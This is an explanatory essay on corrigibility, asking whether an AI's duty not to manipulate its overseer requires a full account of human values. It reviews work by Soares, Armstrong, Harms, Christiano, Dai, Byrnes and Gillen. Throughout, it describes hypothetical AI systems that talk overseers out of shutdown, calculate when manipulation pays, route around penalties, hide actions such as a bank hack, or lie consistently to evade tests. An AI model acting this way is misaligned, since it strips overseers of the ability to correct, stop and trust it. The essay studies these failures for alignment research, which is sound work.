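# Is non-manipulation as hard to define as human values? An objection to corrigible AI

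## Corrigibility and the demand that an AI not manipulate its overseer

Corrigibility is a property that some AI safety researchers want advanced AI systems to have. A corrigible AI helps its overseer (the person or group entitled to correct it) understand it, change it and switch it off, and does not resist or undermine these efforts. The idea appeals mainly as a fallback, because nobody knows how to give a machine a correct account of what people value (value specification), and an AI that tries to infer people's values from their words and choices (value learning) may get them wrong. If the AI accepts correction, people can find and repair such mistakes.

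One objection is that nobody can build a corrigible AI without first solving much of the problem of defining human values, which corrigibility was supposed to make less urgent. A corrigible AI must not manipulate its overseer, since an overseer whose beliefs and wishes the AI controls is not really correcting anything. But the AI also has to talk to the overseer, and most of what it could usefully say will change what the overseer believes or wants. To tell manipulation from influence that a person has good reason to welcome, one apparently has to know what the person values, or would value after more thought.

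### Why researchers proposed corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper written mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the premise that programmers will probably get a complex goal wrong on the first try. Even crude optimisers find solutions that nobody foresaw. In the paper's example, a genetic algorithm set to evolve an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

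With ordinary software the programmer stops the program and edits it. A capable agent with a goal of its own has a reason to prevent this. Suppose it maximises a utility function U (a rule that scores outcomes) and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Scored by U, a change to U* is a loss. The agent therefore gains by hiding the mismatch, or by persuading the programmers that U is what they wanted all along. Soares and colleagues accordingly ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

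1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems.

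The second condition sensibly names manipulation alongside deception, since a person can manipulate another without lying. Later definitions keep this demand in some form. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) say corrigibility requires an agent to follow an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The word "inappropriately" implies that some influence is acceptable, so someone has to specify which kinds are.

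### A working switch and a persuasive machine

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, but unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that voicing their displeasure will be enough if it does something alarming. But the agent learns from people's reactions whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists being turned off.

An agent can avoid being shut down even if it cannot touch the shutdown button. Suppose the overseer sees the first drugged patients and goes to press the button. The agent tells her, truthfully, that these patients report being happier than ever, introduces her to two who had been in despair, warns her that a sudden stop will put all of them through withdrawal, and asks for one more day. She decides not to press the button, so the agent keeps running even though the button works. Steven Byrnes (2026),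 in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, makes the general point that an AI that talks its supervisor out of wanting a shutdown is no more corrigible, in the ordinary sense of the word, than one that disables the button. This case is awkward because the overseer did need to hear about the withdrawal.

The incentive to manipulate can be calculated in a toy model by Soares and colleagues. The agent acts once, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent receives the ordinary value of its actions; if somebody presses, it receives a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose an honest first act is worth 10 if nobody presses and leaves a 50% chance of a press, while a manipulative one is worth only 9, because manipulation takes effort, but cuts that chance to 10%. With a shutdown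 reward of zero, honesty has an expected value of 5 and manipulation 8.1. Honesty has the higher expected value only if the shutdown reward exceeds 7.75. If the reward is much higher than that, the agent gains by frightening its programmers into pressing the button.

Two inequalities identify the manipulative act in this model as one that has some downside for the agent and makes a press less likely. Soares and colleagues warn that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that goes to extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible, and so reassures its programmers, meets both conditions without manipulating anyone. The mathematics describes an incentive to change the odds of a press, but a human reader still has to recognise which ways of changing them are manipulative.

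Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, which tries to remove the incentive to manipulate without defining manipulation. It adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent then has no incentive to change the odds of a press, but it also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The agent values watching the toss at 5, but it values building an arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the coin has come up heads in every case where the button stays unpressed. By the same reasoning, if the programmers tend to press the button when the agent gets what it counts as good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers. It also has no incentive to make sure that the machines it builds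 obey the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem had no known solution.

### Penalties and the nearest unblocked strategy

A more obvious remedy is to leave the agent's goal alone and penalize manipulation. The usual reason for expecting this to fail is the nearest unblocked strategy problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that if a goal makes some plan X look best and the programmers add a penalty that covers X, the new best plan is likely to be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

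The entry gives the example of an AI that aims at human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts to research a new one. They penalise the AI for forcibly drugging people, and it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to, then running an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. Each patch works only until the AI becomes capable enough to think of the next option.

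A penalty on manipulation invites the same sequence. If programmers forbid false statements, the AI can still choose which true ones to make. If they also require it to mention every relevant fact, it can still choose the order and emphasis, or speak when the overseer is most tired. *Corrigibility*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, concludes that the penalty gives the AI an incentive to bring its operators to the same decision in some way the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues also object that even if the definition had no gaps, the agent would still be searching for ways around the penalty. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs that search, even if its builders expect the search to fail.

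According to Arbital, the problem arises only under three preconditions: the AI searches for whatever serves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every plan similar to a forbidden one, and the AI lacks an exact criterion of what is good in that domain. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because checkmate is exactly defined. The third precondition leads to the objection. Programmers write patches because they lack a complete account of human values. If they could give the AI one, Arbital notes, a single instruction to avoid low-value plans would cover every gap at once.

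Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with his own proposal for a corrigible AI, replied to the Arbital entry that designs of the form "maximise this, except for these bad solutions" looked "totally doomed" to him as well. He took this as a reason to build an AI that does not maximise an explicit goal. The problem is therefore an objection to using penalties to restrain an AI that has a hostile incentive, and a weaker objection to an AI that has no such incentive.

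An exact rule can cover part of non-manipulation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) offers corrigibility as an alternative to "specifying all of human value" and proves that an agent with five ranked objectives is corrigible in a formal off-switch game. The third objective, truthfulness, gives the agent +1 if every sentence it utters is true of the world and of its own observations, and −1 otherwise. This definition doesn't refer to what the overseer values, but it is narrower than non-manipulation, since the agent in the opiate example would score +1. Nayebi's proof concerns a separate list in the 2015 paper, five requirements for the shutdown button alone, which bar the agent from preventing or causing a press but don't include the general condition against manipulating the programmers.

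### The objection in premises

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. A corrigible AI must not manipulate its overseer.
2. It must nevertheless influence the overseer, because it has to report faults, answer questions and explain what its plans would do.
3. So the AI needs a way to tell manipulation from counsel, and one that holds up against a capable search for gaps.
4. No list of forbidden methods is enough, because a sufficiently capable AI could bring the overseer to the same beliefs and choices by methods that look acceptable.
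5. The difference must therefore lie at least partly in where the influence leaves the overseer, compared with where the overseer would have good reason to end up.
6. Saying where that is, across the decisions a powerful AI would affect, requires most of a correct account of what the overseer values or would value on reflection.
7. So corrigibility needs most of value specification.

The first two premises are hard to deny. An AI that said nothing would meet the requirement in the first, but its overseer could hardly understand or correct it. The dispute is over the fourth, fifth and sixth premises.

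Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argues for all three using the case of a valet who helps an old billionaire write his will. He concludes that "strong, long-term corrigibility is a subset of the problem of learning human ...". A subset could still be a small and easy part of the larger problem, so the near-equivalence depends on his other claim, that the AI "has to do almost all the work of establishing human values". Armstrong limits the thesis to strong corrigibility in powerful AIs with long-term effects, and thinks weaker versions are useful along the way.

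Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, sometimes appears to make the same argument, but his claim is different. Commenting on Armstrong's post, Dai worried that an honest AI might shift a user's values through small errors, and might be worse at moral philosophy than at persuasion. He called these questions "orthogonal" to making the AI corrigible. On that view, an AI could be corrigible without solving any of them, whereas on Armstrong's view it would first have to solve most of them. Dai comes closer to the sixth premise in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), which describes corrigibility as modeling the user and then balancing the request, the user's "morals and values" and, above all, the user's control. This makes knowledge of values part of corrigibility but doesn't specify how much the AI needs. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai's list of problems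 he has tried to make others see, has a separate entry for AI manipulation of humans, intentional or not.

Byrnes accepts the third premise but doubts that anyone can meet the requirement it sets. He guesses that manipulation has no exact definition that an AI designer could use, because the everyday concept rests on a confused picture of free will. If Armstrong is right, a full account of human values would settle what counts as manipulation. Byrnes's view is in one way more pessimistic, because there may be no exact answer for such an account to give.

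### Three meanings of "as hard"

Whether non-manipulation is as hard as human values depends on the task.

One task is to define non-manipulation completely, with no gaps for a search to find. By this standard, both non-manipulation and human values look very hard to define, but so do many notions that people use without trouble. Arbital's example is "poisonous", a single word for an extremely complicated set of molecules. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* also suggests that corrigibility might be easier to define than human values, because it may have a simple core that does not depend on their details and would be the same for aliens building their own AI. Its candidate is an AI that reasons as its builders would about a flawed machine, and expects them to correct its errors by observing and acting, "if not manipulated or disassembled". This description leaves "manipulated" undefined,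 so it does not yet answer the objection, though a simple core may still exist.

Having an AI learn the distinction well enough to act on it is less demanding than defining it. Armstrong himself finds it very plausible that an AI could learn from examples to avoid trickery, threats and slanted information. It is harder to get the AI to extend the lesson to cases it was never shown. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer the missing prohibitions from a stock of examples without simply learning to manipulate the human who supplies them. Dai doubted that the learning could be safe, but his reason was specific to Christiano's training scheme, which breaks a task into small pieces. People cannot put much of what they know about being helpful into words, and can apply it only when they see the whole task. How well an AI must learn the distinction depends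 on how hard it searches for ways around it, and any comparison with value learning has to assume the same pressure on both. The consequences of an error may still differ, because an overseer can notice a mistake about manipulation and object to it, unless the mistake itself stops the overseer from objecting.

The most demanding task is to guarantee good behaviour over the long run. Dai's worry about value drift, a gradual change in a person's values that the person did not choose and might not endorse, applies here. An AI could pass every test on a single conversation and still fail at this task, because earlier conversations will have changed the overseer who judges later ones.

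## Armstrong's valet: can influence be judged without knowing what the overseer values?

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong bases his argument on the example of a well-meaning valet, who stands for the AI, and his billionaire employer, who stands for its overseer. The ageing billionaire is writing his will and has to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks the valet to bring the family photo albums to look through while he decides.

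### The will, the albums and the charity

The billionaire won't have time to look through every album, so the photographs on top will count for most. A valet who puts charming pictures of one nephew there can change the will without saying anything false, and Armstrong readily calls this manipulation. A better valet brings a representative cross-section, or asks which criteria the billionaire wants to use and picks representative photographs that bear on them. Since he can ask, this valet doesn't need to know what his employer values.

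Armstrong then makes the billionaire's answer unreliable. The billionaire claims to care only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery. Gentle coaxing would get him to admit it. Should the valet coax him? If the coaxing fails, should the valet choose photographs with flattery in mind anyway? And if only plainly manipulative techniques would bring out the admission, should he use them?

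Or perhaps the billionaire is going senile and partly knows it. He wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he denies how far he has declined, and his picture of his younger self is badly wrong. The valet could keep the present man in control, or the younger man, or the younger man as the present one imagines him. The valet has to choose among these before he can judge which photographs are fair.

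In the last version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism (a movement that tries to find where money does the most good) or towards charities with low administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or emphasize health, animals or economic development. All of these fit the billionaire's current values, because those values are so undeveloped.

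The charity version is the hardest for anyone who hopes to judge influence without a theory of values. In the flattery version, a tactful valet could say openly what he suspects and let his employer answer. In the charity version, the billionaire has no settled view for the valet to leave alone and has asked to be influenced.

### From methods to outcomes

Armstrong thinks a list of forbidden methods is not enough, because an AI might be able to convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation. He infers that corrigibility has to be defined by its outcome, by comparing what the person ends up doing, believing or valuing with some idealised version of what that should have been.

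Armstrong concedes that the AI might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, or only what a person's values depend on and not the values themselves. For example, it might know that the person ought to value whatever is in a locked safe without having looked inside. He doubts that needing to know only this much would save the AI much work in either case. He also asks why, once the AI has established what people value, we shouldn't have it pursue those values directly.

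The argument against lists of banned methods is convincing if the AI is that persuasive. If the AI is weaker and its gentle methods often fail, a list would still prevent much manipulation. The inference that influence must be judged by its outcomes is less secure, since two valets could have the same conversation with the billionaire, word for word, for quite different reasons. Even if Armstrong is right that the valet needs a standard for where the billionaire should end up, that standard might be easy to define.

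### What the billionaire would have valued anyway

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed penalising any difference between the person's values after the AI acts and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. This standard involves no ideal. Harms called it a bad choice because it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy, but he knew of no better formula.

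Suppose one nephew would get 60% of the money if the billionaire saw no albums, 50% after a fair selection and 70% after a slanted one. If the penalty applies to the will, the valet receives the same penalty for either selection, because both move the result by ten points. The penalty is smallest when the selection leaves the share at exactly 60%, so the valet does best by showing the old man whatever confirms the opinion he already had.

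Byrnes makes a similar criticism in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that plain true information can change what a person wants, so the penalty applies to informing people as well as to manipulating them. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. In his view, an AI may tell him that a store is closed, because this changes his plan to go there but not how he judges outcomes. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless it does so to offset some other pressure on his values. Byrnes then added a note that he had perhaps overstated the criticism, though he still had no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

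The reply allows the valet to tell the billionaire ordinary facts, but it also allows the slanted album. How kind each nephew has been is a matter of fact, so a valet who misleads the billionaire about it doesn't change the billionaire's terminal values and isn't penalized.

The charity case has the opposite difficulty, because the penalty can apply to honest teaching. The billionaire has asked for a tutor, and an honest tutor on animal charities might well have to describe how pigs live. The valet can avoid the penalty only by refusing to teach or by giving a lesson that leaves the billionaire's values unchanged. Sometimes it isn't clear which side of Harms's line a change falls on. A new concern about administrative costs could be a belief about which charities work or a dislike of waste for its own sake, and the billionaire himself may not know which.

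The baseline also includes everyone else's influence. If a greedy nephew would have manipulated the old man in the valet's absence, the valet stays closest to the baseline by letting the nephew do so, or even by persuading the old man on the nephew's behalf. Harms accepted this criticism and suggested comparing only over the present moment, so that the baseline becomes what the person values if the AI does nothing right now. An AI could then protect its overseer from outside manipulation on request. But the baseline now changes as the person's values change, so each day's comparison starts from the values the AI left him with the day before.

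Harms conceded that his approach requires the AI to develop at least a rough understanding of human values, so that it can avoid disrupting them. He still thought it an advantage that nobody has to supply a correct account of those values in advance. That seems right, because predicting what the billionaire will value tomorrow if left alone is much easier than working out what he ought to value. The bigger problem with the inaction standard is that it gives the wrong answer about both the albums and the charity.

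### Harms's wider measure and its withdrawal

The comparison with inaction was half of a formula for corrigibility. The other half measured power. For Harms, a person has power when their actions bring the world into line with their values.

His example is a queen, Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and who orders her favourite nine times out of ten. If her servants bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 to her on average. Had the orders come from somebody with randomly chosen tastes, her meals would have been worth 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants never make mistakes, it rises to about 57. If they read her face and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, she eats well, but her power falls to zero because her orders make no difference.

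Harms scored an AI by how much it raises the overseer's power compared with doing nothing, multiplied by how similar the overseer's values remain to what they would have been. Because the two are multiplied, the AI cannot make up for rewriting someone's values by giving them more power. The power factor also seems right for the case of the albums, because a valet who misleads the billionaire weakens the link between the old man's values and the will he writes, even if those values stay the same.

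In November 2025 Harms withdrew the formula because of an error in the power half. Power is the difference between two quantities, so an AI can increase it by raising the first or lowering the second. In the first, a person gives an order that does not match their values, as if by mistake, and the result is scored by the values the order expressed. In the second, the order does match the person's values, but the result is scored by different values drawn at random. An AI that can tell these situations apart gets the highest score by obeying mistaken orders and, when an order is sincere, making the world as bad as possible by the widest range of values. Because real people's orders are mostly sincere, Harms concluded that his formula would reward an AI for becoming incorrigible and ruining the universe.

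Harms considered dropping the second quantity. The AI would then have a reason to accumulate power whenever its instructions were ambiguous, since power is useful for most things the overseer might want. He kept the formula only as a cautionary example, though he still thought corrigibility a promising target. The error did not involve separating manipulation from counsel, so it is not evidence that doing so is impossible. But it does remove the part of the measure that might have detected the slanted album.

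### What he would conclude on reflection

Another baseline Byrnes considers is what the person would eventually conclude alone, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI is giving counsel if it pushes people towards those conclusions and manipulating them if it pushes them away. This suits the charity lesson much better, because the valet may change the billionaire's values as long as the change brings the billionaire closer to the view he would have reached without help.

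To apply this standard, though, the valet has to know where the billionaire's reflection would end, which is the knowledge Armstrong said the valet would need. Byrnes adds that the end point may not be well defined, that a person given literally infinite time might go mad, and that many people might never arrive at true beliefs. He also wonders whether an AI built this way would be corrigible in the present, and whether the standard defines manipulation at all or is a separate goal close to ambitious value learning.

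The invented will shows another problem. Suppose that after ideal reflection the billionaire would leave the nephew 70%. The slanted selection raises the nephew's share from 60% to 70%, so it counts as counsel, while the fair selection lowers it to 50% and counts as manipulation. Yet most people would say that the valet who slanted the selection rigged the will and happened to get a good result.

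Armstrong allows for a ban on certain methods in addition to the outcome standard, and such a ban would apply to this valet. He could also reply that the billionaire, on reflection, cares about how he is persuaded as well as who gets the money. Either way, knowing the right division of the estate doesn't settle whether the valet manipulated anyone. Knowing why the valet chose those photographs would help.

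### The valet's motive

In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he thought Armstrong had assumed that any useful safety property must concern the outcomes of an AI's actions, whereas corrigibility as Christiano uses the word also concerns the motives behind them. Suppose the valet steers the charity lesson towards administrative costs. He is not corrigible if he does so because charities are then easier for him to evaluate, but he is if he does so because he has noticed that the billionaire is very frugal. Ideally, Shah added, the valet would describe every approach that he expects to persuade the billionaire and ask the billionaire which he would endorse.

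This means the valet needs to know less. He needs some evidence about the billionaire, such as his frugality, and an honest wish to help him, but not a complete account of what the billionaire should value. Shah's standard also gives the expected verdict on the slanted album, provided the valet chose it to get the money to a particular nephew.

Shah admitted that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motivations, though he thought the problem was tractable. Christiano's suggestion of asking the AI what it is trying to achieve is one possible test. Shah also hoped that a training procedure could give high confidence, short of proof, that an AI is motivated to help people and not to manipulate them.

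But his standard is permissive. He counts basically all of Armstrong's ways of teaching the billionaire about charities as corrigible, so long as the valet has no ulterior motive. Two equally sincere valets could therefore give the billionaire quite different values, one leading him to donate to hospitals and the other to farm animal charities, and Shah would fault neither. This may be acceptable if corrigibility is meant to keep the overseer able to correct the AI. It is inadequate for the strong, long-term version that Armstrong was attacking, in which corrigibility is meant to ensure that the overseer's values develop well over many years.

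### When refusing to answer is also an influence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, proposed a different solution. In some situations an AI may have no corrigible action available, and it should then say so. The valet could tell the billionaire that he cannot teach him about charities without shaping his values, and do nothing further.

In August 2018 Armstrong accepted that this makes corrigibility immune to the valet case. He doubted that it leaves the AI much to do, since a powerful agent affects the future in many ways and will inevitably influence people. The following month he described a case in which even refusing does harm, based on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false. In Armstrong's version, Petrov has already decided not to report the apparent attack when his AI asks whether he needs advice.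 He asks for documentation on computer malfunctions, and the AI has a few minutes and two introductory texts. It can predict that Petrov will warn his superiors, and perhaps set off a nuclear war, if it starts with one text but not if it starts with the other. It can also predict that if it says it cannot answer, the exchange will have disrupted his thinking and he will warn them.

The AI should presumably have kept quiet at the start, but it no longer can. One commenter replied that it should choose the text by the features Petrov himself would care about, such as whether it is accurate and gets to the point, and ignore what he will decide after reading it. People normally pick textbooks this way, and it gives an answer whenever one text is better by Petrov's own standards. Armstrong objected that people's preferences about how to deliberate are no more consistent than their other preferences.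 If the AI ignores the outcome, he argued, the result may be a random walk, which here could end in nuclear war, or may depend on some hidden pressure in the way its rules were written. He thought it safer to take the outcome explicitly into account.

### The weaker corrigibility that Armstrong accepts

Armstrong kept working on a moderate kind of corrigibility despite his conclusion about the strong kind. One of its ingredients is indifference, the idea that Soares and colleagues tried applying to the shutdown button. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an indifferent agent that learns its values from people as it goes but has no motive to manipulate the learning. An indifferent valet would gain nothing from the billionaire choosing one charity over another. He might still influence the choice by accident, but would have no reason to push it in a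 particular direction.

*The limits of corrigibility* adds three more ingredients. Researchers could study how an AI rigs a person's choices and how to counteract this rigging, which would help with an AI too persuasive to trust. They could train an AI to give informative and accurate answers, a subproblem that Armstrong thinks may be solvable with examples or formal methods. And they could use adversarial agents to reveal whatever is bad about a proposed outcome, as a second valet might point out what the first had left in the albums.

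Armstrong compares these techniques to training wheels. They would make AIs safer to use as advisers or tools while people work out an adequate account of human values. At best, he says, they turn the AI's manipulation of a person into a random walk rather than a goal-directed process. That is a large improvement. If a hundred conversations each shift someone's view by one point, the view moves a hundred points when every shift is in the same direction, but typically only about ten when the directions are random.

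## Christiano's act-based agent: predicting what the overseer would object to

Armstrong's valet needs a standard for where the billionaire should end up, but Christiano proposed an AI that would not need one. His act-based agent chooses each action by predicting what its overseer would want it to do next. People generally don't want to be manipulated, so an agent that predicts their wishes reasonably well should avoid manipulating them, even if nobody has defined manipulation.

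### How the agent chooses

In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano uses the term for learning systems that attend to their users' short-term preferences. Some imitate what the user would tell them to do, and some infer the user's immediate aims, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Approval-directed agents take whichever action the user would most approve of. The term "short-term" is loose. A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game and live a fulfilling life. Act-based agents work from the more immediate of these preferences, though Christiano admitted he couldn't say exactly which differences among them matter.

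Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Arthur predicts how happy Hugh would say he was with each possible action, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything at the time. Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give if he had many assistants, a very long time to think or the benefit of hindsight.

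Suppose Arthur is running the drug programme from the 2015 paper, and Hugh is on his way to the shutdown button. Arthur could stop at once. He could warn Hugh about withdrawal symptoms and then stop if Hugh still wants him to. Or he could introduce Hugh to two grateful patients, hoping to change his mind. If Arthur predicts that Hugh would rate these options 6, 9 and 2, he gives the warning and then obeys. He has to predict the ratings Hugh would give before meeting the patients, because Hugh might give the third option a 9 after they had won him over.

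Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) explains shutdown in the same way. The agent turns off because the overseer prefers that it turn off. It doesn't need new evidence that its goal is wrong, or a finely balanced reward of the kind Soares and colleagues tried to construct. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If that agent gets the values slightly wrong, it and the overseer become adversaries. An act-based agent can be wrong about many things and still know that people who press an off button want the machine to turn off.

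The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. It doesn't take an action if people can't understand how that action helps them. Christiano thought this was tolerable if users, with help from other AI systems, stay within "striking distance" of the agent, so that they can work out in a few days whether a decision it made in seconds was sound.

### Why an objection might be easy to predict

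Christiano doesn't expect anyone to specify corrigibility in a form that is both simple and useful to an algorithm, and he doesn't think anyone needs to. If Arthur is considering an action precisely because it would mislead Hugh, Arthur should have little trouble predicting that Hugh would object. Christiano argues that it is much easier to look at a description of a plan and answer "is agent X being misled?" than to devise a strategically deceptive plan. Yudkowsky had suggested that such judgments only seem easy to humans, but Christiano thought they were objectively easier than devising the deception.

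The claim is convincing for deliberate manipulation, but much less so for influence that nobody planned. To plan the meeting with the grateful patients, Arthur has to model what Hugh believes now, what he will believe afterwards and what he will fail to notice. An agent that can do this has most of what it needs to predict Hugh's objection. The claim also weakens the argument from gentle methods, since Hugh would object to covert steering however pleasant the conversation was.

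Hugh's rating also depends heavily on the description. If Arthur describes the meeting as a chance to hear from the people affected, Hugh might rate it 8. He rates it 2 only if the description includes how Arthur expects the meeting to affect Hugh's decision and why Arthur wants that effect. The prediction is easy once the judge has this information, so the agent has to provide it.

Christiano limited the claim to situations like those the agent met in training. For other situations, he proposed adversarial training, in which researchers search for cases that make a system fail and train it on them. He also expected plenty of evidence long before AI became superintelligent, and expected smarter agents to predict their overseers better.

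### A basin of attraction, and how far testing reaches

The first such agent will still make mistakes, but Christiano is optimistic because corrigible agents should help to remove them. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, including any distortions, whereas a corrigible agent would build successors that share the overseer's preferences. It would do so because even a rough idea of those preferences is enough to predict that the overseer would want the idea improved. Christiano calls this a basin of attraction, since many imperfect starting points lead towards the same place. He compares such agents to walkers at the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

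If Christiano is right, an AI's first notion of manipulation can be crude, so the task is easier than the objection implies. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai gives the basin of attraction as Christiano's reason for thinking a corrigible act-based agent is safer than ambitious value learning, which tries to get human values right directly. Christiano granted that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and that designers would have to make those changes unlikely.

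Harms had relied on the same picture, but in November 2025 he said it hid a serious difficulty. Two agents can behave almost equally corrigibly but be built very differently. A nearly corrigible AI might need a different architecture to become fully corrigible, and a redesign that large could move it out of the basin. Harms still thought people were more likely to recover from a near miss at corrigibility than from one at human values.

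Jeremy Gillen, whom Harms credits with persuading him, published his own criticism the following month in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He thinks the basin really describes engineers testing a design, finding faults and fixing them, and he counts Christiano's act-based agents among the proposals that rely on it. His analogy is a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks but not what a storm does to rusted bolts, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Training against each visible fault may only teach the AI to pass the tests, leaving the engineers with no visible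 faults to fix.

One of Gillen's examples bears on Christiano's forecast about smarter agents. A person who seeks the approval of an imagined mentor may picture the mentor so precisely that he knows the mentor's blind spots. He can then avoid whatever the mentor would notice and still do things the mentor would condemn on reflection. Better prediction of the overseer therefore helps only if the agent is predicting whether she would object if she understood what it was doing. An agent that predicts only whether she will actually object gets better at manipulating her as its predictions improve.

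A commenter asked why an AI couldn't report such problems as it ran into them. Gillen agreed that this could happen, especially where an AI's knowledge slowly outgrows its overseer's, but thought that most such changes would come too quickly. He considers the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining faults that would survive every test, and he concedes that this method may exaggerate the risk. Still, manipulation does seem a bad case for iteration, because the engineers depend on somebody noticing the fault, and successful manipulation prevents that.

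### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

In a 2018 comment on *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano suggested a way to notice manipulation. Suppose his AI starts a conversation to make him value X, and he asks what it is trying to achieve. If it answers that it is trying to make him value X, he tells it that he doesn't endorse being influenced this way and that it should be conservative about doing so. A corrigible AI would then change its behaviour.

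An incorrigible AI could lie. Christiano would then ask it related questions and look for inconsistencies. To avoid being caught, the AI would have to keep a growing set of false answers consistent, which is a more brazen failure of corrigibility than its behavior in the original conversation. He thought a series of such tests could separate an AI that behaves corrigibly from one that works hard to undermine people's understanding. He hoped to base a definition on this contrast because it had "no blurry ground". The definition could be useful even if people rarely ran the tests.

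Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen. But he said true answers can mislead, especially if the AI has a reason to manipulate. If asked about its purpose, the valet's AI could truthfully reply that it wants to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies.

It would help if the billionaire asked why those photographs were on top, what the AI expected him to do after seeing them, and whether another fair selection would have led to a different will. An AI that answers these questions fully has told him what he needs to know. One that answers truthfully but gives as little information as possible is trying to keep him from understanding, which puts it on the wrong side of Christiano's contrast. But the billionaire has to think of the right questions, and someone has to judge when an answer leaves out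 too much. So the test replaces the problem of defining manipulation with the problem of recognising an informative answer, which Armstrong was more hopeful about.

### Toast, a bank and value learning

Dai raised a different question in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. Christiano had said that an AI would be incorrigible if it asked itself what the user wants and then which behaviour is best according to those values. He wanted the second question to be what the AI should do, given that its first answer is its best guess about the user's values. Dai asked why that didn't "collapse into value learning", albeit a kind that accounts for uncertainty and the benefit of finding out more.

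Christiano answered that uncertainty about the values wasn't enough. The AI also has to remember that they are supposed to be the *user's* values, since this determines what would count as learning more about them. It has to monitor its own planning too, and recognise that a step such as making sure a meddlesome human can't stop it is bad. Even for a small task like making toast, the AI should either look for the fastest way to do it corrigibly or weigh a method's pros and cons while devising it, and never look simply for the fastest way.

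This differs from ordinary value learning because the restriction applies to every search the AI runs, including those for trivial ends. But the restriction depends on the word "corrigibly", which nobody has defined. In Christiano's scheme, its meaning would come from the people who supervise the individual steps of reasoning, and he admitted that he didn't know exactly what they should do.

In Dai's other example, he asks the AI to make some money, and it undetectably hacks into his bank, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano considered this a failure of competence rather than corrigibility. He thought a capable agent would probably avoid it, and that it wouldn't push the agent out of the basin. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that people would correct it for a visible one, or if it cut back its usual ways of informing people.

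Of Christiano's answers, the one about the bank conflicts most directly with Armstrong's view that corrigibility needs nearly all of human values. The AI can be badly wrong about theft and still be corrigible, as long as it is right about concealment. For that, it only needs to know that its user wants to find out what it has done. This is much less than knowing his whole morality, though it is still knowledge of what he values.

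### Which preferences count

The agent's behaviour depends on which of Hugh's verdicts it predicts, since he might give one rating now and another after a year of study. Christiano distinguishes between preferences as elicited, which Hugh would state today, and preferences on reflection. A commenter on Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (IDA is Christiano's larger training scheme) illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Its neural network suggests a chess move at once, but the program may prefer another after searching through many continuations. Both preferences are about the next move, but the second is based on more computation.

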